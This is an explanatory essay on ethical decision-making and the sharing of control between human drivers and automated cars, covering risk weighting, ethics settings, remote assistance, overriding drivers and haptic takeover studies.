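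Specialists can supply better reasons for a car's planner to consider, but not the weight each reason should get. Suryana and colleagues drew 13 categories of reasons from their interviews, including fairness, local norms, efficiency, comfort and the environment. One specialist wanted extra distance when something blocks the view, another thought the duty to avoid harm should cover animals, and a third thought designers should not rely on drivers staying alert. Engineers can use the list to notice what a planner has left out, but not to resolve a conflict between fairness and comfort, let alone one between the interests of a pedestrian and a cyclist.

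Law is a useful source of values for a car's control system because legislatures and courts have the authority to settle conflicts between values, and because other road users know the main rules and can predict what a law-abiding car will do. Law also excludes some preferences found in surveys. German law, for example, forbids weighing people by personal features in an unavoidable crash. But lawmakers wrote most traffic rules for human drivers, who can interpret a phrase such as "reasonable speed". Engineers have to turn such phrases into numbers, which often means making the moral choice themselves.

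### Are dilemmas too rare to matter?

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises an argument by the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids that trolley cases are a poor model of driving. In a trolley case, someone makes a sudden choice between two known outcomes, whereas traffic involves uncertain risks that change continuously.

This is a good reason not to program cars with a catalogue of dilemmas. It is a weaker reason to reject planners that score risk, because these planners can use the same method to pass a parked van as to handle the running case. Engineers would have to choose the weights even if no car ever faced an unavoidable crash. Lawlor also points out that philosophers can put probabilities into their examples, as he does with the lorry.

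Rarity does affect where engineers should focus. Gerdes says the duty of care consists largely of simple rules about following distance and speed. These rules apply on every journey. In the running example, a car travelling 10 km/h slower could have stopped in time.

### Can sensors support the estimates?

A car's ethical choices are limited more by the accuracy of its estimates of probability and harm than by computing power. In Cosmos' *Who should the autonomous vehicle kill*, Geisslinger says that his software chooses among thousands of possible behaviours in a fraction of a second. But Gerdes calls an instant calculation of who would suffer least "practically impossible", because nobody knows how the other people involved will move or what a particular impact will do to them.

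Small errors could reverse the decision in the running case, because B's total is only 0.06 lower than A's. A becomes the better choice if the cyclist's expected harm in a swerve is above 0.24 rather than 0.18, or if the pedestrian's expected harm under braking is below 0.24 rather than 0.30.

Some errors also affect certain people more than others. Hölzer notes that children are harder to detect because they are small, and that a system may recognise a group of people less reliably if its training data contained few of them. Current systems cannot always tell how many people are in front of the car. Even a formula that gives everyone equal weight will protect a child less if the software calculates a lower probability that the child is there.

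Defenders of risk-based planning reply that a car has to act on imperfect information anyway. Even to brake in its lane, the car must first detect the people ahead. But braking needs less information than swerving, because it reduces the speed of any impact ahead, whereas a swerve helps only if the planner is also right about the next lane. A cautious planner could therefore leave its lane only when the benefit is larger than the likely error in its estimates. With a difference of 0.06, it would probably stay in its lane.

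### Whose ethics should the car follow?

No ethical theory is generally accepted, and philosophers change their minds about individual cases. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name, later abandoned her view that a bystander may divert the trolley.

People who hold different ethical theories can agree on a rule. Lawlor appeals to safe spaces, Gerdes to the duty of care and Hölzer mainly to uncertainty, and all three would have the car brake in its lane. Someone who wants to minimise total harm could accept the same rule if swerves often go wrong. But if the figures in the running case were reliable, that person would choose B, and Lawlor and Gerdes would not.

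Paulo and Kirchmair propose a procedure for such disagreements. The better a rule fits both public preferences and established moral theories, the more strongly policymakers would favour it. If the result was unclear, they would turn to human rights. Hölzer applies the procedure to age. The public is divided, utilitarians have a reason to favour the young and Kantians reject the distinction, so policymakers would decide by the right to equal treatment. He also doubts that human rights can always select a single policy. The ban on discrimination, for example, does not help choose between A, B and C, because none of them depends on who the pedestrian or the cyclist is.

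Governments already make comparable decisions without settling the ethical theory. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that when governments set a speed limit in a town, they implicitly weigh the risk to road users against the flow of traffic. A legislature could set a maximum acceptable risk for automated cars in the same way, and lower it later if the public thinks it is too high.

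## Can the driver and the car share the decision?

Human takeover and built-in judgement each give the whole decision to one side. Four other arrangements divide it between people and software.

| Arrangement | Who decides | When | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics setting | Owner | Before the drive | The factory setting applies |
| Manoeuvre approval | Driver | A few seconds before the manoeuvre | The car keeps to its default, such as staying in its lane |
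| Remote assistance | Someone in a control centre | While the car waits or drives on cautiously | The car waits or pulls over |
| Overruling | Car | In the last moments before a crash | The car does not ask |

### Ethics settings chosen by the owner

An owner who sets the car's ethical preferences in advance has time to think, unlike a driver in an emergency. Goodall describes a proposal by Anders Sandberg and Heather Bradshaw-Martin, who regard an automated car as its owner's moral proxy. In their proposal, the car should reflect the owner's morals as closely as possible, and the owner should be free to choose its principles and change them later. They concede that this requires more knowledge of moral philosophy than the typical car buyer has.

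In 2017, the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed a simpler control, the "ethical knob". The owner decides only how much the lives of people in the car count compared with the lives of those outside it. The settings range from altruistic, which gives priority to people outside the car, through impartial, which counts everyone equally, to egoistic, which gives priority to the occupants.

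One way to build such a knob is to multiply the harm to occupants by a number *k* between 0 and 1, and the harm to everyone else by 1 − *k*. With the invented figures used earlier for a single pedestrian in the running case, the scores are

braking in the lane: 0.30 × (1 − *k*) + 0.02 × *k*

braking and swerving: 0.23 × (1 − *k*) + 0.03 × *k*

The car picks the option with the lower score. It swerves into the cyclist at every setting below 0.875 and brakes in its lane above that, because the swerve is slightly more dangerous for the occupant. An owner who turned the knob all the way towards self-protection would therefore be favouring the cyclist over the pedestrian, probably without realising it. The knob is better suited to the tunnel problem, where the occupant's life is at stake.

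### The argument for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, also writing in 2017, argued that the state should impose a single setting that minimises the total harm from traffic. They think free choice would leave people worse off by their own standards. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Everyone on the road depends on how their own car behaves and on how other people's cars behave.
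2. An impartial car picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total harm. If a selfish car picks a more harmful one, its occupants are safer, but other people together lose more than the occupants gain.
3. One owner's setting has almost no effect on the danger that owner faces from other cars, so the selfish setting is safer for that owner whatever everyone else chooses.
4. Other owners have the same reason to be selfish, and many of them will be.
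5. Each owner then gains a little from their own car's setting and loses more from everyone else's.
6. Nobody can escape by switching back alone, so only a rule that binds everyone solves the problem.

Suppose a selfish setting lowers the owner's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million, and everyone else's selfish settings together raise it by 3 in a million.

| Owner's yearly risk of death, per million (invented figures) | Others impartial | Others selfish |
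|---|---|---|
| Owner impartial | 4 | 7 |
| Owner selfish | 3 | 6 |

The owner is better off with the selfish setting (bottom row) in both columns, but if everyone chooses it, the risk is 6 instead of 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even an owner who is willing to be impartial may choose the selfish setting for fear that others will take advantage.

The fifth step assumes that people share the danger fairly evenly. Someone who always travels in a heavy car and never walks might be safer if every car put its own occupants first, while someone without a car would face only the added danger. A mandatory impartial setting would lower total harm but would not be in everyone's interest. The argument also supports a common rule more strongly than it supports minimising harm, because a legislature could end the competition just as well by requiring every car to brake in its lane.

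It also gives little reason to forbid an altruistic setting. The very old driver in Millar's example, who would rather die than kill a child, puts nobody else at risk if he is alone in the car. A law could set a minimum level of protection for people outside the car and let owners go beyond it.

A mandatory setting would also need enforcement. Goodall expects many owners to want their cars to put their safety first. Manufacturers could make their software more protective of occupants than the law allows, and even if they could not advertise this, some models might become known for it. The software is so complex that the bias would be hard to prove, so he suggests that government or the industry test how cars behave.

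### Approving a manoeuvre

In cooperative driving, the car proposes and carries out manoeuvres, while the driver only approves, rejects or selects them. A simple example is BMW's lane change, which the driver confirms with a glance. The driver still has to understand the situation but doesn't have to steer or steady the car, which removes the slow physical part of a takeover.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, timed this kind of decision. They had 54 people watch a simulated automated car drive on a monitor. The car announced how accurate its judgements were and then made a spoken suggestion: whether to avoid another vehicle at a junction, whether to overtake, or which of two routes to take. Participants answered by pressing one of two keys. When they had no time limit, they took 3.50 seconds on average. Exactly when timing started is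 not entirely clear, because the researchers describe it in one place as the end of the spoken suggestion and in another as the start of the request.

A second group of 54 people had to answer within 2.5, 1.5 or 0.5 seconds. The researchers scored the participants' choices using ratings from 315 drivers of how much they would gain or lose from each combination of suggestion and decision, weighted by the system's accuracy. The researchers then compared these scores with the best possible score.

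| Time to answer | Average shortfall from the best score |
|---|---|
| No limit | 15.4% |
| 2.5 s | 24.4% |
| 1.5 s | 38.4% |
| 0.5 s | 48.8% |

The first row is not fully comparable with the others because it comes from different people and averages over three levels of system accuracy. But the decline from 2.5 to 0.5 seconds was measured within the same group. With less time, participants more often chose the cautious option when overtaking or picking a route, and more often did what the car suggested when a collision threatened. One participant said, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear."

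If drivers approve whatever the car suggests, the engineers are effectively deciding, even though the driver formally makes the decision. This is worrying in moral situations, because the pressure to agree was strongest in the task with the most at stake. None of the tasks asked participants to decide who should be harmed, which might take longer than judging whether a junction is clear. Drivers in real cars may also need more time than the participants did, since participants had nothing else to do and those with a time limit had practised meeting it.

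At 100 km/h, a car travels 97 metres in 3.5 seconds. In the running case, it would pass the place where the people are standing before most drivers had answered, so it has to brake without waiting for the driver's approval. Asking for approval works much better when the car would have to cross double yellow lines to pass a cyclist, because it can stay behind the cyclist if the driver says nothing. The driver's silence should count as a refusal here, because crossing the lines could endanger someone coming the other way, who has no say in the decision.

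### Asking someone outside the car

A Level 4 car may have no driver, but it can contact a person in a control centre. Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas under the "technical supervision" of a human. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must bring itself to a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor can then approve the manoeuvre, and can also deactivate the vehicle. But the vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people.

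This would handle Lin's example of a branch blocking the lane. The car stops and proposes driving round the branch, and a human supervisor confirms that crossing the line is reasonable. If the supervisor does not answer, the car stays where it is.

Robotaxi companies in the United States use a similar system. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants respond to requests from the cars instead of watching them for trouble. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a car contacts an assistant when it meets an ambiguous situation, and usually resolves the question by itself before the advice arrives. Waymo says that the average wait is a matter of seconds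 and that the car can reject the advice.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote assistants. None would disclose how often the assistants intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether human judgement is a rare backup or a regular part of the driving. The assistants only advise, except at Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

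The senator's staff were particularly concerned about connection delays. Average one-way delays ranged from about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 0.5 seconds. Waymo's delays were 0.15 seconds for assistants in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those in the Philippines. These differences would matter for someone steering remotely, but they are only a small part of the wait for advice that takes several seconds anyway. An assistant who sees an outdated picture may still give the wrong answer.

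More seriously, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, according to a National Transportation Safety Board investigation cited by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. All seven companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. However, a car can reject bad advice only if it detects the danger itself, and it requests help when its own assessment is uncertain.

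Several companies' cars are designed to pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time. This is usually safe for one car but works less well when hundreds need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights. The cars can treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a backlog of requests delayed some answers and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Some robotaxis were also blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if assistants handle each car separately.

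When the inquiry's findings came out on 31 March, Senator Edward J. Markey announced that he was preparing a bill covering remote assistants' location and qualifications, delays, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He also asked the federal road safety agency to investigate. Of the bill's topics, reporting would be the most useful for judging remote assistance as a form of ethical oversight, especially if companies had to record which advice their cars rejected and why.

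### Overruling a human driver

Sometimes the car intervenes while a human is driving. Automatic emergency braking already does this when the sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver is not braking enough, and most people accept it.

Automatic emergency braking is easy to justify because the only freedom it takes from the driver is that of hitting someone at a higher speed, which nobody has a right to do. It lasts only a moment, and in many cars the driver can cancel it by pressing the accelerator hard. It helps whoever is in front of the car and usually endangers nobody else, although a driver following too closely may run into the back.

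Overriding the driver's steering is harder to justify. Suppose a person is driving in the running case, sees the people ahead and swerves towards a cyclist he has not noticed. The car could block the steering and brake in its lane. This would protect the cyclist, but the car would hit the people on foot, whom the driver was about to miss, at 41 km/h. The car would have overruled the driver and changed who was harmed. Engineers could have the car resist the driver's steering without locking the wheel, as in blended steering, but they would still have to decide whom the resistance should protect.

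### How sure does the car have to be?

A car that overrules its driver may be wrong about the danger. In 2012, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, who study how people work with machines, used probability theory to examine when a machine may take authority on its own initiative. The calculation below uses invented figures to illustrate the problem and is not their model.

Suppose that in one out of every 1,000 situations that look dangerous, the driver really is about to hit someone. The car detects 99% of these cases, but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the driver is failing is

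(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

Even with such accurate sensors, about 91% of interventions would be unnecessary, because real failures are so rare. Whether the car should intervene anyway depends on what a mistake costs. It should do so if

*q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

where *q* is the chance that the driver is failing, *B* is the harm that a justified intervention prevents, and *C* is the harm that an unnecessary one causes.

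Let *B* be 1. If needless braking causes a harm of 0.02, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.018, so the car should brake. If a needless swerve causes a harm of 0.2, the right side is 0.18, so the car should not swerve. The same evidence can therefore justify taking over the brakes but not the steering.

The car can get better evidence by warning the driver first. If 80% of failing drivers ignore a warning, compared with 10% of drivers who are in control, then the chance that a driver who does not react is failing rises from 9% to 44%. At 44%, the swerve would be justified too. But in the running example, the car would have to brake while it waited for a reaction.

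### A fuzzy rule for taking control

*When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over control?* (Narayanan, 2019) presents software designed to decide when taking control from a driver is morally justified. The software uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the speed is high-risk" can be partly true, with a truth value between 0 and 1.

The software has three inputs: distance to the vehicle in front, position in the lane, and speed. The first two are measured on a scale up to 10, where a high number means danger. One reasoner evaluates whether taking control is right or wrong, which represents the car's duty to act. A second evaluates whether taking control is good or bad, which is supposed to represent the effect on the driver's autonomy. A third component combines their outputs into a score from 1 to 10. The car should take control if the score is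 6 or more, and should not if it is below 5.

Take a car with a distance reading of 8 and a lane reading of 9, travelling at 75 mph (121 km/h). With Narayanan's published settings, the calculation is as follows:

1. The distance and the lane position are both fully high-risk, with a value of 1. Speed counts as high-risk from 40 mph and fully so from 80, so its value is (75 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.875.
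2. Both reasoners have a rule that taking control is right, or good, if all three inputs are high-risk. The rule applies as strongly as its weakest condition, which is 0.875.
3. The right/wrong reasoner converts this into a score of about 7.7, and the good/bad reasoner into about 6.9.
4. The final score is about 6.5, so the car takes control.

Suppose the car is in the middle of its lane, at the same distance and speed. The lane reading is no longer high-risk, so the rule for taking control does not apply. The rule against taking control needs all three inputs to be low-risk, so it doesn't apply either. The software returns the neutral value of 5.5, which Narayanan calls a grey state. It would return the same value for a driver heading straight for the people in the running case, even though the car should brake in that situation.

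Narayanan chose the settings for demonstration, and designers could fix this fault by adding rules. The treatment of autonomy would be harder to fix. The good/bad reasoner uses the same three inputs as the other reasoner, and none of them contains information about the driver, such as whether he is asleep or swerving on purpose. Narayanan also argues that the software reduces human bias because it learns detailed rules from data it generates itself, but those data depend on the principles and risk curves he gave it. In a second version for dilemmas, one principle he calls uncontroversial is that avoiding a pedestrian is good if the pedestrian is young, which many people would dispute.

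### The guardian angel

Maurer, Erbach and colleagues (2018), in *Designing a Guardian Angel*, tested how drivers react when a car overrules them. The 24 participants, recruited from the engineering company Bosch and a German university, drove manually in a simulator. On one route, a police car sped across a junction just as they pulled out, and their car braked and steered slightly to the left to avoid it. On the other route, the researchers distracted them with a smartphone task so that they would miss a turning, and the car braked hard and made the turn for them. During the interventions, half of the participants heard beeps and half heard a spoken explanation.

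All but one of the 24 wanted the safety function in their own car, while opinions about the missed turn were mixed. This fits the moral difference between the two cases. Missing a turn costs the driver a few minutes, which they may prefer to having the car take over the steering. The decision to pull out in front of another vehicle is not the driver's alone, because it endangers the people in that vehicle.

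When a later questionnaire asked about trust in general terms, only eight participants preferred to hand over control in critical situations, while ten were undecided and six wanted to drive without automation. People may like a particular intervention that has just saved them without accepting the general principle. The simulated car also never made a mistake. Fourteen participants wrote that they would stop using such technology after an error, and a real system would sometimes intervene for no reason.

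Drivers' reactions also make it difficult to give them a veto. Most participants kept their foot on the accelerator while the car was avoiding the police car, apparently because they had not yet reacted. A system that treated a pressed accelerator as an objection might have abandoned the manoeuvre when it was most needed. During the unwanted turn, however, participants steered, braked or accelerated against the car because they objected to the turn. The car would have to use pedal and wheel movements to distinguish an objection from a delayed reaction.

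Maurer and colleagues suggest that drivers should be able to switch off the comfort function. Letting them switch off the safety function would be harder to defend, since that choice, like a selfish ethics setting, may most endanger people outside the car. But this reasoning supports an override that the driver cannot switch off only where the car is reliably better than the driver. Emergency braking is the easiest override to justify, because it needs the least information and seldom moves the danger to someone else.

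Almost all participants wanted a warning before the car took control, though an emergency may not leave time for one. They were also unsure when they could drive again. After the car had avoided the collision, one of them asked it, "may I now drive again?"

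## How can control pass smoothly between car and driver?

A smooth transition should be clear enough that the driver does not have to ask whether he may drive again. Steadiness is equally important. The steering and speed should not change suddenly, the car should stay near the middle of its lane, and the driver should not brake without a reason or feel overloaded.

Researchers can measure most of this. Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, recorded how far the car drifted across its lane, its highest sideways acceleration and the number of steering corrections per minute. Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire. Doubt about who is driving is harder to measure. Rössger, Acevedo and colleagues (2024), in *The Rolling Robot and the Human Brain*, use the term mode awareness for a driver's knowledge of what the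 automation is doing and will do next. They warn that nobody is driving if the driver relies on the automation to be in charge while the automation relies on the driver.

### A planned transition, step by step

Suppose a Level 3 car is approaching its motorway exit at 100 km/h while the driver reads. The times below are only an illustration.

1. **First notice.** A minute before the exit, about 1.7 km away, a short message announces that the driver will soon have to take over.
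2. **Takeover request.** With 30 seconds left, the car shows a steering wheel symbol, sounds a tone and asks the driver to take over. The system keeps driving.
3. **Getting ready.** The driver puts the book down, looks at the road and mirrors, and takes the wheel. A camera and sensors in the wheel register this.
4. **Transfer.** The driver starts to steer, and the system reduces its own share of the steering over several seconds.
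5. **Confirmation.** A new symbol and a sound show that the driver now has full control.
6. **Return.** On the next motorway, the car shows that automation is available. The driver presses a button, and lets go of the wheel only after the car confirms that it is driving.

Researchers have tried several versions of the early steps of a handover. *When there is no rush to take over* divides the takeover request at a motorway exit into information, a warning and a command, and reports a simulator experiment with 32 drivers. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, some drivers were allowed to sleep. The simulated car raised the backrest, announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds and sounded a tone every 5 seconds. The tone became continuous after 25 seconds, and the car stopped after 30.

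More time does not always lead to more successful takeovers. *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control* combines data from several simulator studies. Some drivers failed to resume control when given 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds to do so. The success rate was lowest with 4 seconds, but it was also lower with 10 than with 6, 8 or 15. Differences between the studies may explain the lower rate at 10 seconds.

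### Asking the driver to watch first

A monitoring request asks the driver to watch the road without taking control. The car can issue one when a takeover is merely possible, so it can come much earlier than a takeover request.

Lu tested this in a simulator at the Technical University of Munich with 41 people, 38 of whom provided usable driving data. The participants played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself through a town at 50 km/h. In one drive, the car said "Please monitor" 12 seconds before each of five zebra crossings. At two of the crossings, pedestrians stepped out from behind an obstacle, and a takeover request followed 5 seconds before the car would have hit them. In another drive, the participants received only the takeover request.

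| Average result | Monitoring request first | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| First hand on the wheel | 0.38 s before the takeover request | 2.64 s after it |
| First braking after the takeover request | 1.86 s | 2.30 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |
| Hardest braking | 8.4 m/s² | 8.7 m/s² |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 20.6 | 26.5 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in hardest braking. Lu calculates that braking 0.44 seconds earlier at 8 m/s² takes another 13 km/h off the car's speed. The early requests caused needless braking in only one of 114 approaches to an empty crossing, and 31 of the 38 participants preferred the system that issued them. The benefit would probably be smaller in a car that brakes by itself, because Lu's simulated car switched its automation off at the takeover request and slowed only slightly.

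In a final drive, the car issued a monitoring request but no takeover request, as if its sensors had missed the pedestrians. Three of the 38 participants hit them, although all three were looking at the road with their hands on the wheel. They said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request. The others braked after 2.37 seconds on average, compared with 1.82 seconds the second time the car had issued both requests. Participants had learned to wait for the takeover request even when they could see the danger.

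Drivers may learn to ignore monitoring requests, just as they may ignore takeover requests, if they seldom have to act on them, so designers have to choose places where a takeover is reasonably likely. A zebra crossing is easy to choose because it appears on a map, so the car can issue the request before it detects anyone. In the running example, the map may not show any sign that people could step out. If the car had detected a broken-down van 12 seconds ahead, or 333 metres at 100 km/h, it could have asked the driver to watch.

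### Sound, light and vibration

Liang and colleagues list in a table an experiment that compared every combination of a visual signal, a sound and a vibration, with drivers who were either on the phone or watching a video.

| Signal | Takeover time, phone call | Takeover time, video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
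| Visual and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

Drivers responded faster to any pair of signals than to any single one, by 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, but adding the third signal to the best pair did not help. Response times varied far more between drivers than between signals, with standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.35 seconds. A second signal is still useful, because a driver wearing headphones may miss a sound and one looking at a phone may miss a light.

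Seat vibration can also indicate a direction, and van Dintel describes earlier research that used it this way. But the meaning has to be obvious. If the left side of the seat vibrates in the running case, the driver may think that there is danger on the left or that he should steer left. If the cyclist is on the left, a driver who took it to mean "steer left" would steer into the cyclist.

### How much should the car explain?

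A car can continuously display its confidence level, for instance with a strip of coloured light. According to Lu's review of such displays, drivers who had them were better prepared for critical situations. But continuous displays distract drivers from what they are doing, and drivers who want to watch a film may ignore them. A brief message at the right moment avoids both problems. Before a planned exit, the driver has time to read why they are needed and how far away the exit is, but in an emergency, reading an explanation would take their eyes off the road.

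A warning could also identify who is at risk, but this would affect the driver's motives for taking over. Judging by Ju and Kim's survey, "You are in danger" would prompt more people to take control than "Pedestrians are in danger", and many of them would be trying to save themselves.

It would be more even-handed to mark where people are without showing who will be hurt. Van Dintel mentions research on projecting traffic information onto the windscreen. Such a display could put the same symbol on everyone the sensors detected, including the cyclist in the running case. This might help a driver avoid someone he had not noticed, but he might also assume that an unmarked space was empty. Whether it would change drivers' motives is an open question.

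When the driver has more time to decide, the car should explain more. A driver deciding whether to cross double yellow lines to pass a cyclist needs to know that the car's sensors cannot cover enough of the road ahead to rule out oncoming traffic. Withholding this might make the driver more willing to approve the manoeuvre, but the approval would then have little value as a moral judgement.

### Blending the steering

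When the driver starts to steer, the simplest approach is to switch the system off at once. Engineers call this traded control. The alternative is to combine the two steering inputs for a while:

steering command = *α* × driver + (1 − *α*) × system

Here *α* is the driver's share of authority, which rises from 0, when only the system is steering, to 1, when only the driver is steering.

Suppose the system is holding the steering at 4° through a bend and the driver's input is 0°. An instant switch changes the command from 4° to 0° in a single step. If *α* rises evenly over two seconds, it equals *t*/2 after *t* seconds, and the command is

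(1 − *t*/2) × 4° = 4° − 2° × *t*

The steering therefore changes by 2° per second, which gives the driver time to notice and correct it. If the driver is already holding 3°, the steering command falls only from 4° to 3°, and if he is holding 4°, it does not change, however quickly control passes. So a system could wait until the driver's steering is close to its own before handing over its share of control.

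If the driver stays passive, the car will still leave the lane. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h through a bend with a radius of 620 metres, so it needs a sideways acceleration of about 1.25 m/s² to follow the road. Suppose too that this acceleration is proportional to the steering angle, and that the car has 0.85 metres to spare on each side of its lane. After an instant switch, the car drifts ½ × 1.25 × *t*² metres and crosses the line after 1.2 seconds. With the two-second ramp, it drifts 1.25 × *t*³ ÷ 12 metres and crosses the line after 2.0 seconds. Even with a four-second ramp, it crosses after only 2.5 seconds. A system handing over in a bend should therefore raise *α* in response to the driver's steering, not simply as time passes.

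Two seconds may also be too short for a driver who does respond. In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded 15 drivers taking over in an emergency. The drivers hardly steered in the first second after the request, steered too far between about 2 and 6 seconds, and became stable after that. A two-second ramp starting at the request would give these drivers full control just as their steering became most erratic. The sample is small, and drivers in a planned transition might take more or less time to settle.

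### Guidance through the steering wheel

The formula treats the driver and the system as if they had separate steering wheels. Most cars have only one, joined mechanically to the front wheels, so the driver and the system cannot set different steering angles. But they can apply different torques, or turning forces, to the steering wheel. Suppose the driver applies 3 newton metres to the left while the system applies 2 to the right. The net torque is 1 newton metre to the left, and the driver feels the system's resistance.

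In haptic shared control, engineers use this resistance to communicate with the driver. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* compares this approach to riding a horse, where the rider indicates a direction through the reins while the horse can still watch the ground and avoid danger. In a simple version, the system's torque grows with the difference between the current steering angle and its target angle. The driver feels a gentle pull towards the system's path and can override it by pushing harder.

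Guidance can also help a driver who is ready to steer. *Transferring From Automated to Manual Driving When Traversing a Curve* explains that the tyres push the steering wheel back towards the centre in a bend, and the system's torque balances that push. If the torque suddenly disappears, the wheel starts to turn back and the driver has to stop it. Reducing the torque gradually lets the driver feel the load and take it over.

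Blending works badly when the driver and the system have different plans. Suppose the driver steers 10° left to avoid an obstacle while the system steers 10° right. Either manoeuvre might succeed, but an equal blend gives 0°, and the car drives into the obstacle. In the running case, a half-completed swerve could strike both the people ahead and the cyclist. When the two plans lead to different sides, the car has to follow one of them.

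### Trials of haptic guidance

*Automated Driving Systems* (2022) tested haptic guidance after a sudden takeover request. In a simulator, the car was driving itself at 80 km/h when a pile of boxes fell onto the road 100 metres ahead, leaving the 23 drivers about 4.5 seconds to change lanes. Before the request, they were doing one of three tasks or nothing. When the guidance was on, a small force on the steering wheel helped them steer around the boxes.

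| Activity before the request | Collisions without guidance | Collisions with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Naming the colours of printed words | 20 of 23 | 6 of 23 |
| Taking screws out of a bag | 18 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Writing a text backwards on a phone | 15 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

Overall, collisions fell from 74% to 30% of trials, and the reduction was statistically significant for each of the three tasks. Drivers also followed the ideal path more closely after every task. After naming colours, for example, their average error fell from 4.8 to 2.9 metres. According to the abstract, the guidance reduced the distance to the obstacle, but the average distance increased in all four conditions, for example from 3.5 to 6.1 metres after the colour task.

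The guidance significantly shortened reaction times only after the colour task, from 1.36 to 1.09 seconds. The researchers timed reactions by the movement of the steering wheel, which the guidance could turn before the driver did, so the system may have caused part of the improvement. Drivers who had been doing nothing reacted quickly and often overrode the guidance, which may be why they gained less from it.

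Van Dintel compared haptic guidance with an instant switch in 600 takeovers by 30 drivers. The drivers played a game while the car drove itself at 100 km/h, then had 5 or 7 seconds to avoid a stationary vehicle. Either way, they took over by steering or braking. The system then stopped steering if it used the instant switch, while under haptic guidance its influence dropped and stayed at a lower level, so the transfer was partial and *α* did not rise gradually to 1.

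Drivers with guidance wandered less from their usual path and steered clear of the obstacle sooner, but they passed closer to it. The effects on wandering and passing distance were both about 0.6 standard deviations, as calculated from van Dintel's test statistics, which used ranked data. So the smoother method was not safer in every respect in this experiment.

The design of the guidance probably explains the smaller gap. It always spread a lane change over 4 seconds. Drivers with a 5-second time budget took about 2 seconds to react, so they reached the obstacle before the lane change was complete. Drivers and guidance also pushed against each other more when drivers had 5 seconds than when they had 7. Four drivers hit the vehicle after an instant switch and one did with guidance, but these numbers are too small to show a reliable difference. A logging error shortened the time budget in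 45 of the 150 instant-switch takeovers meant to have 7 seconds, and van Dintel analysed them with the 5-second ones.

*An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) continuously adjusts the system's share of control during the transfer according to the driver's performance, and aims to finish with steering that suits the driver's habits. In simulated lane changes, the car followed its path more accurately and steadily than with conventional methods. Trials with human drivers were still to come, so the result does not show how much real drivers would benefit.

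Control of speed can also pass gradually. *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of CACC* (2024) deals with cars that keep close distances by exchanging data with the vehicles ahead. It compares a direct takeover with two forms of shared control, one that gives the human a constant 30% of the authority and one that steadily increases the human's share. Sharing control made the takeover longer but reduced the swings in speed. As long as the human had less than 32.7% of the authority, disturbances did not grow as they passed from car to car. A complete takeover exceeds that limit, so the driver may first need more distance from the car ahead.

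### Matching control to the driver

Drivers recover at different speeds, so handing over control at a fixed rate will be too quick for some and too slow for others. *RDAS* describes a method that bases each side's share of control on the driver's current ability. It also names the risks of sharing control: steering that swings back and forth, a higher workload, and instability while the shares are changing.

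A driver's ability to take over is hard to measure. *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control* found that how soon drivers first looked at the road and put a hand on the wheel predicted whether they resumed control successfully. But Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, cite evidence that eyes on the road and hands on the wheel are weak signs of a safe takeover. These findings are compatible, since one concerns whether people resume control and the other how safely they do it. The three people who hit the pedestrians in Lu's last drive would have passed checks of both their eyes and their hands.

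Sun and colleagues instead infer the driver's condition from steering and pedal use. Their model represents three human limits: errors in judging distance, a strong reaction to objects that approach quickly, and a delay between deciding and acting. The software keeps many estimates of these limits and gives more weight to those that best fit the driver's latest actions. It then predicts the next few seconds and flags a takeover that looks unsafe. In tests with 41 drivers, it detected dangerous takeovers more often and earlier than versions with fixed estimates. This could allow a car to help only the drivers who need it.
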